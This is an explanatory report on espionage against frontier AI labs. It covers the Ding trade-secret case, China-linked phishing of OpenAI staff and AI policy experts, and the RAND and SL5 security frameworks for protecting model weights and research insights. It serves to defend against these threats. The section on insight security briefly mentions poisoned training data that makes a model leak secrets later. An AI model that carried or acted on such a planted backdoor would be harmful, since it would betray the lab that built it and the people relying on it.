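Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences for each of seven categories of trade secret. The first, theft of trade secrets, means taking a secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, including the thief, while knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. The second, economic espionage, carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must also show that the person knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it.

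Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied were not legally trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn workplace rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee", one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury deliberated for three hours on 29 January 2026 and convicted him on all 14 counts.

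The judge, Vince Chhabria, doubted the espionage verdicts, mainly because of the timing. Prosecutors had presented Ding's uploads between May 2022 and April 2023 as the theft, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023. He then cited national AI policy to investors, applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and planned to sell services to state bodies. Prosecutors replied that a jury could infer he had planned this from the start. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was clear. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

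On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place. He found no evidence at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), and selling a product to a state is different from spying for it. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

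On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

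On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, along with a MiraclePlus investment company and three related entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The underlying law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a major theft of American trade secrets, so the department didn't have to show that the Chinese state was involved. Rongshu, which offered Ding the senior post, is not among the five entities listed in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

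The acquittal changes little for a lab trying to protect its secrets, because Google lost the same files whether Ding meant to serve a government or get rich. The ruling matters more for how people describe the case, which is good evidence that an engineer can keep taking AI infrastructure secrets out of a large company for a year, but not that Chinese intelligence recruits AI engineers.

### Where hiring ends and theft begins

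Rongshu would have done nothing wrong by hiring a Google engineer for his skills. California, where Google and several other AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Federal trade secret law also prevents a judge from blocking someone's new job merely because of what the person knows.

Employees take their general skill and experience with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has learned to debug a large computing cluster can do it for the next employer. Trade secret law covers only information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Ding indictment describes Google's access restrictions, confidentiality agreements and staff training partly to prove that Google had taken such steps.

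Copying documents before leaving is the clearest sign that someone has stolen secrets rather than just used their experience. It leaves a record, and few people need their old employer's chip specifications to use their own skills. Information that someone remembers can also be a trade secret, but then a court has to separate it from what any experienced engineer would know. This is hardest for the short research ideas that RAND's experts worried about. If a researcher joins a rival lab and suggests an approach that worked at the last one, the two labs may disagree about whether that is experience or theft.

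Google's employment agreement prohibited outside work that related directly to its business, so Ding would have broken it by working for Rongshu even if he had never copied a file. Google could have dismissed him for that. His lawyers were right that being a bad employee is not a crime, but the jury found that he had also committed crimes.

The same law applies when the new employer is American and no foreign state is involved. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, took confidential files before he left and later ran Uber's competing programme. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a longer term than Ding's, and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and more than $756,000 in restitution to Waymo, as Google's project is now called. According to the Department of Justice, the judge called the theft "the biggest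 trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

A person with a genuine offer can therefore accept the job, but should leave every file behind and ask a lawyer about anything the old employer treated as secret. The new employer should want the same, since it can be sued over material it never asked for. If an employer asks a candidate to bring documents, or to describe unpublished work in detail before making an offer, the candidate has good reason to end the conversation.

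### Recruits and volunteers

Three cases are too few to show how often a recruiter starts the process. The best long-run figures come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies the reliability of people with access to secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), by PERSEREC researcher Katherine Herbig, examines 209 Americans whose spying or related offences had become public.

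Among those who began spying after 1990, about 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services brought in about 60 per cent of the recruits, or roughly a quarter of the whole group, and relatives or friends brought in the rest. The volunteers looked for a buyer themselves, often by contacting an embassy, as Aldrich Ames had in 1985.

Herbig also found that money was the leading motive during the Cold War, but that divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, became more common after 1990. Her earlier report, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), covered 173 people and found that about 80 per cent of those who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment. These figures suggest that a company that watches only for debt and sudden wealth will miss many of the people it is worried about.

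Moinian fits the recruited minority, and the money seems to have mattered to him. Ding fits neither group well, since nobody has shown that an intelligence service recruited him and he didn't volunteer to one. He wanted to run a company, and the documents helped him look capable of it. AI labs may see more people like Ding than like Ames, because a lab's secrets have a commercial market and an engineer can hope to profit from them without dealing with an intelligence service.

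Herbig worked from public sources, so she could count only people whom the authorities had caught and named, or who had defected. Counterintelligence officers watch embassies, which may make volunteers easier to catch and inflate their share of the count. Only about a third of the 209 people fall into the period since 1990, so a few more cases could shift the percentages. Most of the people in the study had access to government secrets, and many had security clearances, unlike most AI researchers.

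The figures are also a poor measure of lures. They end in 2015, before most of the known online recruitment, and they probably omit people who answered a false consultancy's questions without realising it was false. The true share of recruits today could be much higher. Still, the volunteers are a reason not to rely only on warnings about recruiters. Limiting access and checking unusual copying carefully work against both recruits and volunteers. Insider-threat programmes, which look for signs that someone with legitimate access may cause harm, combine these two measures.

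### Suspicion of Chinese-born scientists

Two of the three defendants were Chinese nationals, and all three cases involved China. Critics object, with solid support from recent history, that publicising such prosecutions leads employers to treat every Chinese-born scientist as a possible spy.

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to pursue economic espionage and other threats that it linked to the Chinese government. It soon took up cases against academics over undisclosed ties to China, many without any allegation of spying. Several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, while only about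 a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft. The high share doesn't prove bias by itself, because a programme aimed at the Chinese state will reach many Chinese citizens, including hackers in China, but the weak cases against academics are harder to defend.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then its head of national security, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in the department's decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

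Surveys suggest that the damage was considerable. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics were probably more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group. A 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, and the University of Arizona did have one. About 42 per cent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Both surveys asked academics rather than engineers at AI companies, whose experience may differ.

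Ding's case raised the question again after the initiative had ended. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2025). He still let the charges go to trial. In June 2026, he rejected a defence claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2026). His remark deserves weight because he had seen the evidence, and his later decision to acquit Ding of some of the charges partly supports it. The remark applies less to the theft charges, which he upheld and which prosecutors had also brought against Levandowski.

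It is difficult to ignore employees' origin completely, because Chinese intelligence takes it into account. Xu directed Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, to collect background reports on possible recruits, who were engineers and scientists born in China or Taiwan. A service may expect a shared language and family ties to help it make contact, and it can also use relatives in China to apply pressure. Employees born in China or Taiwan may therefore receive more approaches than their colleagues. But the choice of targets does not show how many of them agree, and an employer who treats the target of an approach as a suspect gives that person a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

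Origin is also a poor guide to who will cooperate. A company that had watched only its Chinese-born staff would have missed both Moinian, an Army veteran, and Mallory. It would have spent most of its effort on people who had done nothing, and might have lost some of them to an employer that trusted them more. This would badly harm frontier labs, since many of their researchers were born in China.

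Labs can base their protections on employees' access and conduct rather than on where they come from. Ding was exposed because he moved confidential files to a personal account, ran an undeclared company in the same field and had a colleague scan his badge while he was abroad. Each of these would be a reason to investigate an employee from any country. A lab can require everyone who works on its most sensitive systems to declare outside jobs, and it can apply the same checks to large file transfers no matter who makes them.

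Such rules affect some employees more than others. Google limited network access for anyone who travelled to China, but the limit will affect employees with parents there far more often than their colleagues. A lab can reduce the burden by explaining the rule, lending travellers a clean laptop and making clear that a family visit will not be held against them. It should also check whom its security team questions, because staff can apply a neutral rule unevenly without noticing.

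## Known approaches to AI lab employees and AI researchers

Nobody has shown that a spy approached Linwei Ding before he copied Google's files. The best public evidence that foreign hackers approach people in AI comes from two email campaigns, which security researchers link to China. In 2024, the hackers emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a customer with a problem. In 2026, they emailed AI policy experts, posing as well-known people in the field. Neither campaign used fake recruiters, although the 2026 emails worked in much the same way as a job offer.

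### The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 hackers used a free email account to send AI experts an attachment that would install malware. The sender complained of problems with an AI tool and asked to be put in touch with technical staff. *Security Brief*, by the American email security company Proofpoint, counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation.

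Proofpoint did not name the organisation, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted at the time. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a case study of the suspected China-based group behind the emails, made the name public that October. Proofpoint and OpenAI are almost certainly describing the same campaign, since the month, the malware and the cover story all match, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. Fiegerman's news report on the disclosure, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024), can make it look like a second attack.

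OpenAI heard about the emails from an outside source. Its security team then contacted the employees it thought were targets and found that existing filters had kept the messages out of their work accounts. The hackers had also emailed personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover, and OpenAI doesn't say separately whether those messages were blocked. If an employee had opened the attachment, the malware could have taken screenshots and copied data from the computer.

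Proofpoint found signs that the operators behind the emails spoke Chinese, but it could not link them to a particular state objective with high confidence. It thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, and noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to the technology. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on the same day. The news story can hardly have prompted the campaign, though the policy behind it might have.

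OpenAI also banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the hackers. The users of these accounts had asked for help with code and software flaws, and for variations on a job recruitment message. No evidence shows that they sent the message to anyone at OpenAI, but this is the closest known connection between a group that attacked a frontier lab and a recruitment lure.

The campaign is good evidence that hackers were interested in a frontier lab's staff in 2024, but it is too old to be a reliable guide to the methods they use today.

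### TA419's invitations to AI policy experts

TA419 is Proofpoint's name for a hacking group it considers aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (1 October 2026) is the first public report on the group. According to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026), TA419 has tried since at least April 2025 to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. The group already followed defence, energy and foreign policy, and Proofpoint sees AI as an extension of those interests.

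In February 2026 the group emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The email asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The request was believable because the US military's use of Claude was already a subject of public debate and a company might well want an outside opinion. The analyst is the known target, and no published account mentions a break-in at Anthropic, although some headlines give the impression that the hackers went after the company.

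The campaign resumed on 8 July. Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, reports that TA419 first impersonated Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and then the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Some of the emails invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for help with a report, supposedly for the Senate's foreign relations committee, about supply chains and export controls for AI.

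The hackers sent a malicious link only to people who replied to their first message, claiming it led to more information about the project. It opened a fake Microsoft file-sharing page, where the hackers could capture the login and enter the account even if its owner used one-time codes. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, also mentions files containing malware, but Markovic and Mascellino describe only the theft of logins.

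Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations and did not name them. In *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Engler received an email, apparently from Parker, inviting him to join a new AI policy project. He thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked other people in the field and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name.

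It is unclear whether anyone else was deceived. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian summary, reports that the analysts found no confirmed break-in or data loss, and that the campaign may have been larger than it seems.

Proofpoint links TA419 to China by its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. The malware and servers are stronger evidence than the targets, which fit what Chinese intelligence is thought to want, but other governments also want to know what the US will do about AI exports. China's embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

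### What the hackers wanted

Proofpoint told Reuters that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan presents this as an interest in policy instead of technology, but Proofpoint said "alone", which does not rule out technology theft.

The policy explanation still fits these emails better. The targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, who rarely have access to model weights or training code. Their mailboxes are more likely to contain draft recommendations, comments from officials and arguments about which rules are politically possible. Beijing and Washington disagree over export controls and, as Mascellino notes, over distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

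A stolen mailbox would also help with later attacks. The hackers could learn from it who knows whom, how they write to each other and what they are working on, and use this to make the next invitation more convincing. They could even send it from the victim's real account. Proofpoint has not reported that TA419 did this, but it expects the group to keep impersonating real experts.

According to a House committee, Chinese state-linked hackers had already used this method in Washington in 2025, when they impersonated Congressman John Moolenaar. Moolenaar chairs the House's select committee on competition with China, so an email from him would have seemed natural to a trade lawyer, just as one from Parker did to an AI policy researcher.

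### Why an invitation to advise works like a job offer

A job offer gives a stranger a reason to contact someone who, in turn, has a reason to reply. An invitation to advise does the same with people who are happy in their current jobs. Policy researchers want to influence decisions, and their employers and funders judge them partly by who asks for their opinion. An offer to join a committee or contribute to a Senate report can therefore tempt them as much as a higher salary tempts an engineer.

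The TA419 emails also fit two of the principles that Burkett took from Cialdini, authority and commitment. A former White House official has authority. Replying to her is a small commitment, and someone who has agreed to hear more can hardly object when she sends a link to the details.

Several of the warning signs of a fake consultancy were missing. The published accounts mention no fee, and there was no unknown company to look up. Anyone who searched for Parker would have found a real person with the right career, but nothing to confirm that she had sent the email. The hackers also didn't have to set up a company or interview candidates, because they could rely on the reputation Parker had built over decades.

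An invitation is easier to check than a job offer, however. Engler could ask his colleagues about the invitation without embarrassment, while the Binance engineer, who was quietly looking for work, could not easily ask his about the interviewer. Anyone who knew Parker could also have asked her directly. AI policy is a small field, which helped the hackers choose a familiar name but also helped Engler discover the impersonation. Mascellino quotes Proofpoint's advice to treat unexpected contact about one's own subject as a possible pretext and to confirm it through a separate channel.

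Lab researchers receive similar requests to review conference papers, attend university workshops and advise governments on safety standards. A hacker could fake any of these, and many researchers would feel rude ignoring one that seemed to come from a senior colleague. TA419's known targets were policy experts, though, and there is no public evidence that the group has tried this on a lab's technical staff.

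### Accounts from researchers and students

Engler and Parker gave the strongest accounts from individuals. Both spoke under their own names, one as the recipient and the other as the person impersonated, and their descriptions fit Proofpoint's findings. But neither works at a frontier lab, and the sender did not offer a job.

The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a much-cited account published by the student newspaper in May 2025, is harder to assess. It describes a man who called himself Charles Chen and falsely claimed to be a Stanford student. He first contacted a student, whom the newspaper calls Anna, with questions about networking. Later he encouraged her to visit Beijing, offered to pay for the trip and sent screenshots of a bank balance to prove that he could. He also knew things about her that she had never told him. When he publicly asked her to delete her screenshots of their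 conversation, she sought expert help and went to the authorities, who found that he had no connection to Stanford and had approached several students over a number of years.

There is reasonable evidence that someone used this false identity. Elsa Johnson, who co-wrote the article, told Catholic University in a podcast interview that her interest in the subject began with "the Charles Chen situation". In March 2026 she told a House committee that Chen had contacted her on Instagram in her first year. Her testimony gives the story a named witness, but she may be the student called Anna, so both accounts may come from the same person.

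The evidence that he worked for Chinese intelligence is weaker. The newspaper relies on unnamed China experts who thought it likely. According to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her*, the FBI privately told Johnson of its concerns about surveillance linked to China but has not commented publicly on the details.

The Chen case also has little to do with AI. Nearly all the students he approached were women researching China, and he offered them travel instead of work. His early approach resembled a recruitment lure, in that he asked a harmless professional question and then offered something of value. But he may have wanted their opinions and contacts, or wanted to get them to China.

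The Stanford Review makes much broader claims about AI. Anonymous faculty members told its reporters that people outside the intelligence services collect research methods, software and laboratory know-how for China, particularly in AI and robotics. One Chinese student said that many of his compatriots have handlers. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and checked their accounts where they could. Sources who fear for relatives in China have good reason to stay anonymous, but the article names no AI project that lost information and no AI student who received a false job offer.

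The newspaper also concludes too quickly that a 2017 Chinese law requiring citizens to support intelligence work leaves students no choice. One of its own experts describes students who resist by handing over as little as possible. The law's wording doesn't show how many people the authorities have asked for help or how many agreed. The article gives universities a reason to offer students confidential advice, but estimating how much spying takes place would require better evidence.

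The evidence for seduction is weaker still. TechSpot repeats a report in *The Times* that Chinese and Russian operatives use romantic relationships to get secrets from American technology workers. Most of the sources are unnamed. The one named witness in TechSpot's account, James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, describes many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. He works for a consultancy, and a connection request alone doesn't show who sent it or why.

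None of these accounts comes from a frontier lab employee describing a fake recruiter, a false interview or a suspicious consulting contract. Such an account would be much more useful if it included the date, the name the recruiter used and the questions they asked. Even OpenAI's disclosure omits the recipients' teams, which would help show whether the hackers wanted research, customer data or access to internal systems.

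### No known theft of weights through a fake job

Proofpoint, OpenAI, the Five Eyes agencies and American prosecutors have described no case in which someone used a fake job offer to steal a frontier model's weights. Lawmakers discussing stolen AI secrets tend to hear about Ding, as they did at the Senate hearing covered in *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony* (Macias, 2026). But the files he took contained no weights, and his job offer was real.

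Model weights have also leaked without any reported involvement by a recruiter. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models. In both cases the files seem to have come through people with legitimate access.

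These leaks became public because somebody posted the files online. An intelligence service would keep stolen weights to itself and might run them only on its own computers. The lab would then have to detect the copying itself or hear about it from someone else. No such theft is known, but one could have happened without coming to light.

### Why so few cases are public

There may be few public cases because there have been few attempts. Both email campaigns had fewer than ten known targets, and the Five Eyes bulletin on fake consultancies does not mention AI labs. A foreign company that wants a lab's know-how can also try simpler methods, such as reading the lab's papers or openly offering its engineers well-paid jobs. If a real job offer works, an intelligence service has little reason to invent a consultancy.

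Figures for other professions make this explanation less convincing. Al Majalla's *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West* cites a 2023 estimate by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, that Chinese-linked actors had approached around 20,000 people in the UK through LinkedIn and similar sites. About 33 million people work in the UK, so that is roughly one worker in 1,650. At that rate, about three people at a company of 5,000 would have been approached. The comparison is rough, but recruiters choose people for what they know, and AI researchers know more of value than the average worker, so it would be surprising if recruiters had not approached them.

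Labs may also fail to notice approaches. OpenAI learned about the 2024 emails only from an outside tip, even though its own filters were blocking them. Those filters don't cover consulting calls or LinkedIn chats, and the employee may never realise that anything was wrong. Both known campaigns came to light through Proofpoint, an email security company that can't see those conversations either, so the public cases are probably skewed towards email and away from the methods a patient recruiter would prefer.

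At least one lab may have been complacent about Chinese theft. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risks, told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official who was not worried because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. But a thief could use stolen research without releasing a copy of the original model. Harris heard the story from an insider who was passing on someone else's conversation, so it is weak evidence about labs in general.

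Companies and employees also have reasons to keep quiet about approaches they do notice. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) reported that, according to former intelligence officials, Silicon Valley firms often preferred to ignore espionage rather than suffer bad publicity. More recently, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual, and no customer data had been stolen.

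Even a company that wants to be open has little to gain from announcing a failed approach, because publicity could expose the employee, warn the recruiter and worry investors. The employee may also not want to admit having considered another job. The journalists who published their experience with fake consultancies through ICIJ had more reason to go public, because exposing such schemes is part of their work.

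Governments do not seem to have a full picture either. Senator Jim Banks asked nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how they detect Chinese espionage and whether they have a policy of notifying the government about security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). He probably would not need to ask if the companies routinely published this information. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legal rules that count the unauthorised copying or malicious alteration of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. But that item would not cover an employee turning down a suspicious consultancy offer or describing a training method over the phone.

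Few cases are known, more likely because approaches were missed or not reported than because few were made. Hackers have targeted a frontier lab's staff at least once and AI policy experts repeatedly, and fake recruiters are active in neighbouring fields. Still, it may be that few of those recruiters have tried the labs, because the evidence that they are interested in AI staff is mostly indirect. Labs could help settle the question by publishing how many suspicious job offers and consulting requests their employees report each year, without naming anyone.

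## What security frameworks ask of labs

A lab can plan its defences by deciding how capable an attacker it wants to withstand, even though it can't count the recruiters who approach its staff. The usual scale for that decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on published research and interviews with about 30 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies.

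### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into classes by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines people, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each class has a matching security level (SL), a set of measures that should stop attackers in that class.

| Class | Approximate resources | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
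| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
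| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also has the protections in SL1 and SL2. To decide what belongs at each level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. Experts then estimated which attackers could use each one. A lab needs to defend against every kind of attack its level covers, because even one with excellent software security can lose its weights through an employee who takes a bribe.

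A recruitment lure can come from any of these classes, since a lone fraudster can pose as a recruiter as easily as an intelligence officer can. But a state service that assigns a team to a lab for months, as the Dream Job hackers have done with defence companies, would usually count as OC4. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so even a small one could be a target.

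### How RAND treats deception, bribery and insiders

Social engineering is cheap and carries little risk for the attacker. RAND cites a criminal service that costs about $400 a month and can get past the common forms of multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone. It therefore recommends hardware security keys, small devices that employees must have with them to log in, from SL2 upwards. These keys protect a login against a fake website, but they don't stop an engineer from running a stranger's coding test.

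RAND's description of bribery fits the fake consultancies. The attacker need not say who they are or what they want, so the employee may see the payment as ordinary income. RAND's example is someone paid to try out a product demo. An attacker can also adapt the story to the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks the lab should be more open, or that AI is advancing too fast, might help a supposed ally without being paid. A warning about suspicious payments would not help against that approach, though no public case shows a recruiter using it on a safety researcher.

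Attackers can also use a small favour to extort someone. RAND describes attackers who persuade a person to copy a single file, then explain that copying it was a serious offence and threaten to report it.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. At SL3, RAND assumes the attacker may already be inside and requires a lab to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, restrict what those people can do with them, and run an insider-threat programme. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material.

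Measures against insiders are also the main defence once a fake job offer has let an intruder into an employee's laptop. The intruder then has the employee's access, and the lab's systems may not be able to tell them apart. A control that stops engineers from copying the weights will also stop an intruder using an engineer's account.

The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but gave widely varying estimates of how feasible human intelligence operations are. Few such operations become public, so there is little data to support either the high or the low estimates.

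### What changes when the secret is an idea

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them carried over from the work on weights. Five of the six new ones depend on somebody talking, listening, watching or remembering: elicitation, leaks through former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights later.

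The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights and apply in addition to them. A lab may choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

| Level | Some measures for weights | Some measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weights stored only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive access | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
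| 3 | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; insider-threat programme | Formal compartments; screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; vetting of investors | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; reporting of relationships; travel rules; remote work only from approved places |
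| 5 | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Cleared staff; no remote work on insights; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

Both reports treat hiring mainly as a way into the lab. In what RAND calls candidate placement, an intelligence service trains someone and helps them become a strong applicant. The service does not need to choose a lab in advance, because employers in a field look for similar qualities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for screening new hires from ISL3 onward, but consider planted employees hard to detect even at ISL4, where the main protection is limiting what any one person can learn.

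A fake job interview with a lab researcher counts as elicitation if the interviewer wants an explanation, or social engineering if the interviewer wants the researcher to open a file. Elicitation can also happen in a chat group or technical forum, so a lab can't prevent it by controlling who enters its offices. The measures against leaks through former employees are modest, consisting of confidentiality agreements and a conversation with departing employees about what they may not share.

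The central measure for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, dividing research so that no single person, laptop or account holds all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only those who need to know. By ISL4, encryption and the operating system enforce the boundaries, so a recruited researcher can give away only what is in their own compartment. Internal AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's methods to a member of another, and the hackers in the October 2026 Binance theft used an internal AI tool to take over colleagues' machines.

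### What the SL5 Standard adds

RAND outlined SL5 and said that no lab could reach it yet. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn part of that outline into detailed requirements. They work in the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The project aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

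The document is a first draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and vetting programmes. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls.

Model development and training take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights of the most capable models are held within this network in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single building. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and try out code there directly. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent bulk copying even if every other measure fails. All of this equipment is kept in windowless, shielded rooms without wireless devices, which staff enter through a double set of locking doors.

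The lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside technicians, needs an escort.

**Vetting.** All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government questionnaire on which Shapour Moinian concealed his Chinese contacts. At the two highest levels, the lab also interviews staff and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also after a warning sign or when someone moves to a more sensitive job.

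Critical operations on the weights need authorisation from two people, at least one of whom is a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify this partly by the limits of private vetting, since a lab that can't be certain of any individual should not let one person act alone.

From SenL-3 upwards, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. These rules apply directly to fake consultancies, because a researcher would have to report the new client before it started asking for sensitive information. People at the two lowest levels sign only a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. They may still know who works on what, which is useful to a recruiter looking for someone with more access.

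Vetting is a weaker defence against lures than its prominence suggests. A questionnaire and interviews may reveal debts, lies or undeclared loyalties, but the job-seeking engineer in the October 2026 Binance theft might well have passed both, because he was deceived and no background check can predict who will be. The two-person rule and the isolated network are more useful because they work whether an employee is dishonest, deceived or under threat.

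### One infected laptop at SL3 and SL5

Suppose a researcher at a lab interviews for a job at a start-up. The interviewer is a fraud, and the coding test infects the researcher's work laptop. The intruder can now read what is on the laptop and use the researcher's access to other systems.

At SL2 the weights are already stored only on servers, not on the laptop. But the researcher can access them, and the intruder may be able to do whatever the researcher can. At SL3, software between staff and the weights stops the theft by letting researchers use a model without giving them the file. The software might accept text and return the model's answer, or let researchers run their own code but restrict how much data comes out.

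In RAND's example of such a restriction, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so extracting a one-terabyte model through a single account would take about 83 years. A thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises labs to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. Extracting a copy a tenth of the size would still take more than eight years. An intruder who controlled 50 such accounts, however, could extract it in two months. The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the limit on each one. The intruder could not use a researcher's account to order an authorised copy of the full weights either, because that needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

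A limit enforced in software should be enough against a criminal gang, but an OC4 intelligence service may know of flaws in the software that nobody else has found, and could use one to get around the limit. SL4 therefore builds the limit into hardware.

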